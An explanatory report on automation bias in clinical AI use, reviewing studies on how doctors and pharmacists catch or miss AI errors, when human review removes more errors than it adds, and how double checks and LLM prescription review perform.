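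The eye-tracking study provides direct evidence that readers also search less when they use AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without, and each fixation was slightly shorter with AI. These changes are about 6% and 4%, so they probably explain only part of the large fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked directly at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software hadn't marked them. Searching less isn't always harmful. An earlier study of 12 radiologists, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found that they looked at a smaller area of the breast with AI, but their sensitivity and specificity were similar. An AI that usually marks the right place can save readers from searching everywhere, but this is dangerous when the cancer is in a place it hasn't marked.

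Doctors may also miss errors because an AI's past accuracy has led them to trust it, but this is harder to demonstrate. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, but they had no group that started with wrong ones for comparison. In visual search, people are more likely to miss targets as the targets become rarer, according to Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If the same applies to AI errors, a more accurate AI could make doctors worse at catching the mistakes that remain. The experiments can't test this well because their AI errors were so common, occurring in 12 of 40 mammograms in one experiment and three of six cases in another.

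Time pressure probably matters too, since checking advice takes time. The registration for the Lahore trial lists time constraints, fatigue and financial incentives among the likely causes of automation bias, but the trial did not vary any of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. That could make LLMs a particular problem, because checking an LLM's diagnosis may require almost as much thought as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at it.

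Doctors may also check less carefully if they feel the AI shares responsibility for the decision. In a 2000 experiment with the simulated flying task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer automation errors. In another study, crews of two made about as many of these errors as people working alone, so adding a second checker may not help if both rely on the same computer.

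Doctors usually accept responsibility for their decisions already, so accountability alone may not be enough to make them catch AI errors. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants said that clinical decisions remained the doctor's responsibility. One said of AI answers, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Yet three described cases in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by an LLM's output. Some said they were more likely to accept an answer without enough checking when they had no colleague nearby to ask.

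### Does training help?

In the Lahore trial, planted errors still misled doctors who had received 20 hours of training. Like the team's earlier trial, this one included no untrained doctors, so it can't show how much the training helped.

General warnings that LLMs make mistakes are unlikely to be enough. Most of the German trainees had already seen LLMs invent facts or references, but a doctor can know that errors occur without knowing which answer contains one. Training might work better if doctors practised on cases with known errors and then learned which errors they had missed, though none of these studies tested that.

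### Do explanations help doctors spot errors?

In theory, an explanation lets a doctor find the faulty step in an AI's reasoning. The radiology experiment mentioned earlier, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared different kinds of explanation. In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

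| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Doctors followed it when right | Doctors followed it when wrong | Doctors' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

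The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct. Doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, and the researchers conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Doctors followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. They were more accurate with the reasoning because they followed correct advice slightly more often and because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning.

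The researchers tried to separate the effect of the explanation from that of GPT-4's accuracy. When they adjusted for whether its diagnosis and explanation were correct, the group shown step-by-step reasoning still did best. But when they looked only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. That analysis left out the cases where AI support made the most difference, so it can't rule out a benefit.

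The list's results are more worrying because doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but here they followed the AI's first suggestion in most of the cases where it was wrong. The researchers suggest that five named options make the list look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The comparison is uncertain because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases with each format, and these were not all the same cases. The result is still a reason to test a list with clinicians before assuming it broadens their thinking.

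A persuasive but inaccurate explanation can also increase a doctor's trust without making errors easier to find. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that many explanations are written after the prediction and may not reflect how the AI reached it. For the woman with the cough, a link to the line in her notes that mentions warfarin would be more useful than a fluent paragraph about why clarithromycin is safe, because the doctor could check it in seconds.

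### Does it help to decide first?

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. This should reduce anchoring, and it leaves a record of how often the AI changed the doctor's mind. But the doctor can still defer to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, greater trust in the AI was the main reason.

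Doctors who decide first may also benefit less from good advice. In earlier research cited in the radiology experiment's paper, diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Everett's trial also gave some support to showing doctors the AI's analysis first. Because that trial didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, it could measure what doctors lose by seeing good advice late, but not how much deciding first helps when the advice is bad. Deciding first is therefore most promising where a wrong suggestion would do serious harm and the doctor can make a reasonable diagnosis alone.

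### Warning cues from other models

Software could also flag the answers that need the most scrutiny. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, and planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average from three LLMs made by different companies.

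Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because developers could add the cues to many products at little cost, but the true benefit could be very small. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show whether the rating of each case helped more than the general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

The three raters were not fully independent, because one of them was the model that had given the advice. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Under the registered plan, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

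Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, and it gives a wrong diagnosis. If two models rate the answer at 95% and 94% but the third rates it at only 40%, the average is 76% and the light turns red. If all three make the same mistake and rate the answer at 95%, 96% and 94%, the average is 95% and the light is orange, as it would be for many correct answers. The doctor then sees a wrong diagnosis that all three models appear to support.

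Such shared errors are plausible because LLMs learn from much of the same text. They may all underestimate a rare disease, or lack the same fact because nobody recorded it. If the woman's notes leave out the warfarin, three models that read the notes will all miss the interaction. The trial could not test this danger well because the researchers had planted the errors. GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made, and the other models had no particular reason to share them. A harder test would use the advising model's own errors and measure how often the raters miss them.

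### Doctors also reject correct advice

A doctor who ignores all of the AI's suggestions will never show automation bias, but may do worse than one who follows them. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls rejecting algorithmic advice "algorithmic aversion". Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, which was the main problem with the red alerts in Kenya.

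Any remedy that makes doctors more suspicious of AI advice could reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance. In a hypothetical example, a warning cue reduces how often doctors accept wrong advice from 70% to 40%, but raises how often they reject correct advice from 5% to 15%. For simplicity, we can assume that doctors who reject wrong advice always find the right answer, and that those who reject correct advice always reach a wrong one.

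| | AI right in 500 of 1,000 cases | AI right in 900 of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' errors without the cue | 375 | 115 |
| Doctors' errors with the cue | 275 | 175 |

The same cue prevents 100 errors when the AI is right half the time but adds 60 when it is right nine times out of ten. With the more accurate AI, 30 fewer patients are harmed by wrong advice, but 90 more miss out on correct advice. The warning-cue trial resembles the first column because the researchers planted errors in half of the recommendations. Its overall score included cases with correct advice, so a cue that made doctors reject everything would have lowered the score on those cases. But they would make up a much larger share of the work with an accurate AI.

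Some studies measure how often doctors accept wrong AI suggestions, but not how often they reject correct ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 study of trainee radiologists, counts a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matches a wrong AI suggestion. That definition is sensible, but a trainee could get a perfect score by rejecting every suggestion. Matching a wrong suggestion also doesn't prove that the AI caused the mistake, since the trainee might have made it anyway.

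Looking for copied AI text has a similar weakness. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, reports no systematic difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help, and treats this as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting what the LLM wrote. But the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored useful suggestions.

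A better trial would record each doctor's answer before and after the AI's advice and count four outcomes: wrong answers that the doctor corrected, right answers that the doctor changed to wrong ones, correct advice that the doctor rejected, and wrong advice that the doctor rejected. It would also need a separate group working without AI, since doctors may improve just by considering a case twice. Hospitals could then weigh the four outcomes by how much harm each would cause or prevent. Accepting a false alarm might lead to an unnecessary scan, while rejecting a correct warning about warfarin could lead to a serious bleed.

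## How much risk does a human check remove?

The experiments with planted errors show that doctors miss many of an AI's mistakes. A human check can still be worth having if it removes more harm than it causes. One way to find out is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The safety case for having a doctor or pharmacist review AI output rests on four claims, and a hospital can test each of them.

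| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The AI makes harmful errors | How often it is wrong on the hospital's own cases, and what each error leads to |
| The reviewer can see the errors | The share of the AI's errors that the reviewer notices |
| The reviewer has the time and authority to act | Minutes available per case, and the share of noticed errors that the reviewer corrects |
| Review adds fewer errors than it removes | How often the reviewer changes a correct answer to a wrong one |

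Researchers who study AI oversight in general have proposed similar conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer. Roughly, the person must be able to change the outcome (causal power), know enough to judge it (epistemic access), be in a fit state to do the job (self-control) and want to do it (fitting intentions). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes mixed results in the research on whether oversight works.

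### Errors before and after review

Let *e* be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The wrongful override rate, *o*, is the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The error rate after review is then:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The first part is the number of AI errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the number of errors the reviewer introduces. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 cases with a detection rate of 60% and a wrongful override rate of 2%.

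| | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| AI errors that the reviewer misses | 200 | 40 |
| Correct answers that the reviewer spoils | 190 | 198 |
| Errors after review | 390 | 238 |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but review removes about a fifth of the errors with the less accurate AI and more than doubles them with the more accurate one. This is because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that the reviewer might wrongly change.

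The reviewer breaks even when the errors removed, *ed*, equal the errors added, (1 − *e*)*o*. Solving for *e* gives *o*/(*o* + *d*), which is 0.02/0.62 or about 3.2% here. Below that error rate, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove.

The formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every error they detect. But a doctor might see that the woman with the cough doesn't have pneumonia, then diagnose asthma when she has heart failure. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation about US food benefits, treats noticing an error and correcting it as separate steps, and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they are shown. If our reviewer corrected only 80% of the errors they noticed, the effective detection rate would fall to 48% and the break-even point would rise to 4%.

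Few studies report both how often reviewers correct wrong results and how often they make correct ones wrong, but both rates can be calculated from *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, either a radiologist or an AI product read each mammogram first, and a second radiologist could accept or change the result. Over 1,760 readings, the second radiologists corrected 213 of 446 wrong results (48%) and made 68 of 1,314 correct ones wrong (5%), which reduced the errors from 446 to 301. At these rates, however, review would add more errors than it removed if the first reader were wrong less than about 10% of the time.

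These figures combine AI and human first readings. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI made that reading as when a human did, mainly because the second radiologists were better at dismissing the AI's false alarms. They may therefore have caught more than 48% of the AI's errors.

### Weighting errors by harm

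Most of the drop in total errors in that experiment came from fewer false alarms, which spared healthy women further tests. False alarms fell from 394 to 256. Missed cancers fell only from 52 to 45, because the second radiologists found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed but dismissed 13 that the first reader had found.

A hospital can account for this by weighting each kind of error. If an AI error that gets through does *r* times as much harm as a wrongful override, the break-even point becomes *o*/(*o* + *rd*).

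| Relative harm | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|
| AI error 10 times as harmful as a wrongful override | 0.3% |
| Both equally harmful | 3.2% |
| Wrongful override twice as harmful as an AI error | 6.25% |

With the 10-to-1 weighting, review is worthwhile even when the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases. If each wrongful override counts as one unit of harm, review reduces total harm from 1,000 units to 598, although it increases the number of errors from 100 to 238. With the opposite weighting in the last row, review does more harm than good even when the AI is wrong in 5% of cases.

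The weights depend partly on what the reviewer can do. If a pharmacist doubts a correct dose and phones the doctor, the result is usually a short delay, but overriding correct advice can harm the patient. A hospital can therefore make review safer by having reviewers question the AI's answer before they replace it, at least when the patient can wait.

The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) includes it in a theoretical model of checking AI-written work. In this model, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above a threshold, which is the average time it takes to find an error divided by the extra time it takes to deal with the error later instead of repairing it immediately. In the paper's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with later, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Few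 hospitals would measure the harm from a serious bleed in minutes, and Lijo tested the model's predictions only on AI reviewers. The model still supports making errors easier to find. Halving the time it takes to find one halves the threshold, so checking remains worthwhile for a more accurate AI.

### Why two checks are not independent

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease. The AI misses 100 of them (10%), and a doctor working alone misses 200 (20%). If their mistakes were unrelated, the doctor would miss 20% of the 100 patients the AI missed, so both would miss the same 20 patients, or 2% of the total. But if the doctor misses 60% of those 100, both miss the same 60 patients, or 6%.

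This can happen even if the doctor's overall accuracy stays the same. The same 200 patients the doctor missed could include 60 of the 100 the AI missed and 140 of the other 900. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would expect the doctor to catch 80% of the AI's misses, but the doctor would catch only 40%. To use the formula, the hospital needs the doctor's detection rate on cases the AI got wrong.

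Mistakes coincide partly because some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 software experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program. In a million tests of each, the versions failed together much more often than they would have with unrelated faults.

AI and human errors also overlap in mammography, but less. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, looked at cancers that two radiologists had missed at an earlier screening but experts could see in hindsight. The better of two AI models detected 83% of these cancers, compared with 90% of the others.

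The overlap can be much greater when the doctor sees the AI's output first. In the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers who used the AI typically missed 61% of the cancers it had missed, about twice the share they missed without it. The 60% in the example is therefore plausible.

Amoei and colleagues propose that before hospitals adopt an LLM, they measure how often it and clinicians are wrong on the same cases. Clinicians would record their diagnoses without seeing the LLM's, the LLM would receive the same information, and experts would score both. In a made-up example with 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the LLM in 7.5%. Both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice the 0.71% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

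This audit would need many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if the overlap is more than 1.2 times what chance predicts, and requiring more cases if the result is too uncertain to tell. At the error rates in their example, a doctor and an LLM whose mistakes were unrelated would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts score that many cases, so hospitals would probably have to pool their results. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit.

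### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, particularly when nurses give medicines to children. Both checkers are people, so the evidence isn't directly about AI, but it shows what happens when a hospital relies on a second check in everyday work. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm more than single-checking. None of the studies it covered measured changes in harm. Only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse tells the other what to expect.

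Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University led a study that made this distinction. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses double-checked more than 93% of them, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. The researchers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. Those rates are high because they counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error.

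The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. When double-checking was optional, there were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without one. Nurses may be good at recognising which doses need a second look. But those who asked for a check may also have been more careful in other ways, which an observational study can't fully rule out.

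Westbrook's study could not show how well independent checks work because so few of its checks were independent. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a 2026 trial with 82 nurses, tested this in simulations with planted errors. Nurses checking alone detected 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently detected 77.7%. The pairs should have detected about 89% if one nurse's misses were unrelated to the other's. Independent double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

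Only experienced nurses benefited, with detection rising from 63% with a single check to 83% with two. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 73% with a single check and 67% with two, a difference that could be due to chance. They were less alert as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone, an effect called social loafing. A doctor who knows that software will also check a prescription might relax in the same way, though this trial did not test that.

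Other simulations show how double checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when nurses did their double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not recognise the mistake. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists frequent interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses don't follow the procedure.

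The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) is more optimistic. Its *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites studies in which independent checks detected up to 95% of errors, and calculates that such a check would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. This is the formula above in a best case, with no wrongful overrides and a detection rate of 95%, far from the 66% to 78% in the 2026 trial. ISMP recommends using double checks selectively. An older randomised trial in a clinical setting found that double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines.

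None of this justifies dropping pharmacists' checks. In *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors*, Westbrook told Australian Pharmacist that pharmacists should keep following recommendations for independent double checks until there is more evidence.

### When errors are rare

The examples so far assume that the reviewer's detection rate stays the same as the AI improves. It may fall, because the AI's errors become rarer and people tend to miss rare targets more often. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. About 1% of all the cases the radiologists read had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The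 two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not consistently change. The average effect may be overstated, because smaller studies reported larger effects. The effect was stronger when people learned after every case whether they were right, which rarely happens in a clinic. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rarity did not increase missed lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

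If reviewers of AI output respond in the same way, they will miss more errors but also spoil fewer correct answers. Suppose that when the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, reviewers' detection rate falls from 60% to 40% and their wrongful override rate from 2% to 0.5%. After 10,000 reviews, 110 errors remain, compared with 238 if reviewers had stayed as suspicious as before. But if a missed AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful override, the less suspicious reviewers do worse, with total harm equal to 650 wrongful overrides rather than 598. Reluctance to object is therefore most dangerous where the AI's rare errors are very serious. These studies involved searching images, so they can't show how well doctors would notice a rare error in an LLM's treatment plan.

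One possible remedy is to plant known errors so that reviewers see errors more often. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* studied this approach and notes that the effect was hard to reduce in earlier research. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Planted cases are still a good way to measure a reviewer's detection rate, and Evans and colleagues suggest using them for routine audits.

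### Full review, risk-based review and random sampling

A hospital can have someone check every AI output, only those that seem most likely to be wrong, or a random sample. Suppose again that the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and that reviewers have a detection rate of 60% and a wrongful override rate of 2%. Suppose also that the 1,000 cases with the highest risk scores contain 60 of the errors.

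| Review | AI errors found | Correct answers spoiled | Errors affecting patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 10,000 cases, before use | 60 | 198 | 238 |
| The 1,000 riskiest cases, before use | 36 | 19 | 83 |
| 1,000 random cases, after use | 6 | 0 | 100 |

Risk-based review results in the fewest errors because 6% of the selected cases contain one, which is above the 3.2% break-even point. Full review covers every case, but 99% of the AI's answers are already correct, and review exposes them to wrongful overrides. If AI errors are ten times as harmful as wrongful overrides, full review results in less harm than risk-based review (598 units compared with 659), but it takes ten times as many readings. The time needed depends on the task. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* reports that NHS readers assess about two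 women's mammograms a minute. Checking a long medical history would take far longer.

Risk-based review misses the 40 errors outside the selected group. In the food benefits simulation, reviewing only AI-flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their error target when the AI flagged every error it could detect. Adding ordinary review raised this to 27 because it could also find kinds of errors that the AI never flagged. Similarly, an LLM that has no record of the woman's warfarin could give her prescription a low risk score.

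Random sampling can reveal such errors because every case has the same chance of selection, and it lets a hospital estimate how often the AI is wrong. But reviewers' mistakes can distort this estimate. In the example, reviewers would find 6 of the 10 errors in the sample and wrongly object to about 20 correct answers, so the AI would appear to be wrong in 2.6% of cases instead of 1%. Another expert would need to settle the disputed cases, and the hospital could plant errors to estimate how many real ones the reviewers had missed.

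A sample also has to be large to show that errors are rare. Lijo gives the standard rule that it takes about 3/*q* cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*. That is about 300 cases for a rate of 1% and about 3,000 for one in 1,000. The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 60%, the 300 cases become 500.

Cervical screening laboratories have used another option, which is to check everything quickly. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme, experts recommended a 60-second recheck of every slide that the first screener had judged negative or inadequate, rather than a full second reading of 10% of the negative ones. A full reading of 10% of the slides can find at most about 10% of the missed disease, while a quick check of all the slides that detects 30% of it finds three times as much. At least two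 Welsh laboratories tested the quick check by mixing in slides they knew were abnormal.

Laboratories can also combine these approaches. In *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, a Montreal laboratory gave all 51,792 routine smears a quick look before the full reading and used the results to measure how often each screener missed abnormalities. Smears from high-risk patients always went to a pathologist, even if the screener judged them negative.

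## What does AI change in the pharmacist's check?

AI can help with both of the pharmacist's checks, order review and final verification, but the two catch different errors. If the doctor orders clarithromycin for the woman with the cough and the pharmacy fills the order correctly, the bottle will pass final verification, even though the drug could make her bleed because she takes warfarin. Only order review can catch that error, and only if the pharmacist knows about the warfarin.

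| Stage | What AI can do | Error that could reach the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Order review | Flag interactions, wrong doses and drugs that don't fit the diagnosis | An unsuitable drug or dose |
| Order review | Rank orders so that pharmacists see the riskiest first | A dangerous order with a low risk score |
| Typing the label, between the two checks | Rewrite the doctor's directions in plain language | The right drug with the wrong instructions |
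| Final verification | Recognise tablets from a photograph | The wrong tablets |

### Recognising tablets from photographs

Final verification is repetitive visual work, which suits an image classifier. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their time on final verification, and that 1.5% of prescriptions still contain a dispensing error. They tested a classifier that identifies the tablets in a photograph of a filled bottle.

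In early 2023, 30 US pharmacists compared such photographs with a reference picture and accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist did 100 of these mock verifications with AI advice and 100 without, and the order of the two sets was random. Fifteen pharmacists got "black box" advice, which showed whether the tablets matched in imprint, colour, shape and score line, but not the classifier's level of confidence. The other 15 got what the researchers call uncertainty-aware advice, which also included a chart of the probabilities behind the classifier's prediction. The classifier is normally right about 98% of the time, but the researchers chose images that lowered this to 79%, so that the pharmacists would see enough errors.

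The table shows how often the pharmacists decided correctly. The figures without AI repeat because there was no right or wrong advice to separate them by.

| Tablets and AI advice | No AI | Black-box advice | Uncertainty-aware advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tablets, AI correctly rejects | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong tablets, AI wrongly approves | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right tablets, AI correctly approves | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
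| Right tablets, AI wrongly rejects | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Pharmacists were faster with uncertainty-aware advice than with black-box advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the classifier correctly rejected a bottle, they took 5.4 seconds with uncertainty-aware advice and 6.3 seconds with black-box advice. When it wrongly rejected one, they took 7.6 and 9.3 seconds. Black-box advice never made them faster than they were without AI.

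Lester and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-aware advice protects against the classifier's most dangerous error, approving the wrong tablets. But the classifier made this error on only two of the 100 images, so each group made just 30 decisions on those images. Pharmacists got 25 right with uncertainty-aware advice and 23 with black-box advice, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence for an advantage is stronger where the classifier correctly rejected the tablets, because each pharmacist saw 22 such images.

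Black-box advice actually produced the highest overall accuracy, at 94.2%, compared with 93.1% for uncertainty-aware advice and 91.3% for no AI. Most of the bottles contained the right tablets, and pharmacists with black-box advice rarely rejected those unless the classifier did. In a real pharmacy, an even larger share of bottles is correct. Suppose that a pharmacy fills 10,000 prescriptions, 100 of them with the wrong tablets, and that the classifier is right about 98% of bottles of either kind. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, these would be the results:

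| | Wrong bottles accepted | Correct bottles rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 19 | 535 |
| Black-box advice | 9 | 115 |
| Uncertainty-aware advice | 4 | 600 |

Either kind of advice would protect patients better than none. Uncertainty-aware advice would stop about five more wrong bottles but lead to nearly 500 more unnecessary rechecks. That trade-off may well be worthwhile for dangerous drugs. The projection is rough, though. With 15 pharmacists in each group, a few unusually cautious ones could account for much of the difference. The images without AI also came from a different set, and people may miss more wrong bottles when these are rare.

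The classifier also tends to fail on bottles that people find difficult. In a later experiment with the same type of classifier, 93% of its wrong predictions confused tablets of the same colour and shape (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*). A pharmacy therefore can't assume that a pharmacist will catch the classifier's errors as often as other errors.

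Kim and colleagues also varied the timing of the advice shown to 50 pharmacists. In one version, the advice appeared only after the pharmacist had decided, and only if the classifier disagreed. When this later advice rejected a correct bottle, trust fell about 2 points more on a 100-point scale than when pharmacists saw the advice from the start. The paper reports trust rather than accuracy, so it doesn't establish which timing is safer.

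### Finding errors in prescriptions

Order review is harder to automate because the right answer depends on the patient. For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), Ong, Jin and colleagues wrote 40 fictional hospital cases from 16 specialties, with 91 prescribing errors adapted from reports at their hospital in Singapore. Patients had a median of 13 medication orders. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the drug and the problem and recommended a safe, suitable action.

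Pharmacists working alone dealt correctly with 46% of the errors, and those using the LLM with 61%. The differences between pharmacists alone, the LLM alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), although the combination was the best performer according to the paper's abstract. Six pharmacists are too few to show whether these differences are real. For errors that could cause serious harm, the LLM alone got 52% right, and pharmacists using it got 66%.

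With dosing errors, however, pharmacists did worse when they used the LLM, dealing correctly with 43% of them compared with 52% alone. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between regions and hospitals, and that the model's general training data may not have reflected these differences. Automation bias could then have led some pharmacists to abandon a correct answer. The test may also overstate pharmacists' ability, because it used errors that pharmacists had already caught and reported.

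*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit with simpler prescriptions. The study used Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model from April 2025 that is small enough to run on a hospital's own server, so no patient data had to leave the building. The software looks up each drug by its code and adds the official package insert's sections on uses, doses, contraindications, interactions and special patient groups to the prompt. The LLM then reviews the prescription and gives the evidence for each warning. Adding the insert reduced the share of reviews with a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%.

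Two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital reviewed 213 outpatient prescriptions. One reviewed each prescription alone, and the other with the LLM's warnings. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

| | Pharmacist alone | LLM alone | Pharmacist with LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions found, of 62 | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged, of 151 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
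| Accuracy | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |

Here pharmacists and the LLM together did better than either alone, which few of the diagnostic trials achieved. Together they raised fewer false alarms than the LLM alone and missed only one inappropriate prescription. The pharmacists probably did well because they could compare each warning with the wording of the package insert. Their average time per prescription also fell from 2.3 minutes to 1.1, not counting the time the LLM took to prepare its warnings.

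The result may not extend to more complicated patients. The prescriptions had a median of two drugs, compared with 13 orders in the Singapore cases. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the fault was a drug that did not fit the recorded diagnosis. None contained a clinically significant drug interaction, so the study didn't test whether the LLM would detect one, such as clarithromycin with warfarin. The review was also retrospective, so nobody had to decide whether to hold up a waiting patient's medicine.

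Some LLMs already do better than pharmacists on exam questions. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, gave a 100-question test from training textbooks to 27 Chinese pharmacists and to LLMs released mostly in 2025. On single-choice questions, xAI's Grok 4 scored 94%, compared with 83% to 90% for pharmacists of different ranks. When the task was to find a prescription's faults and propose a remedy, the best LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 0.43 out of 1, while the pharmacists averaged 0.25 to 0.32.

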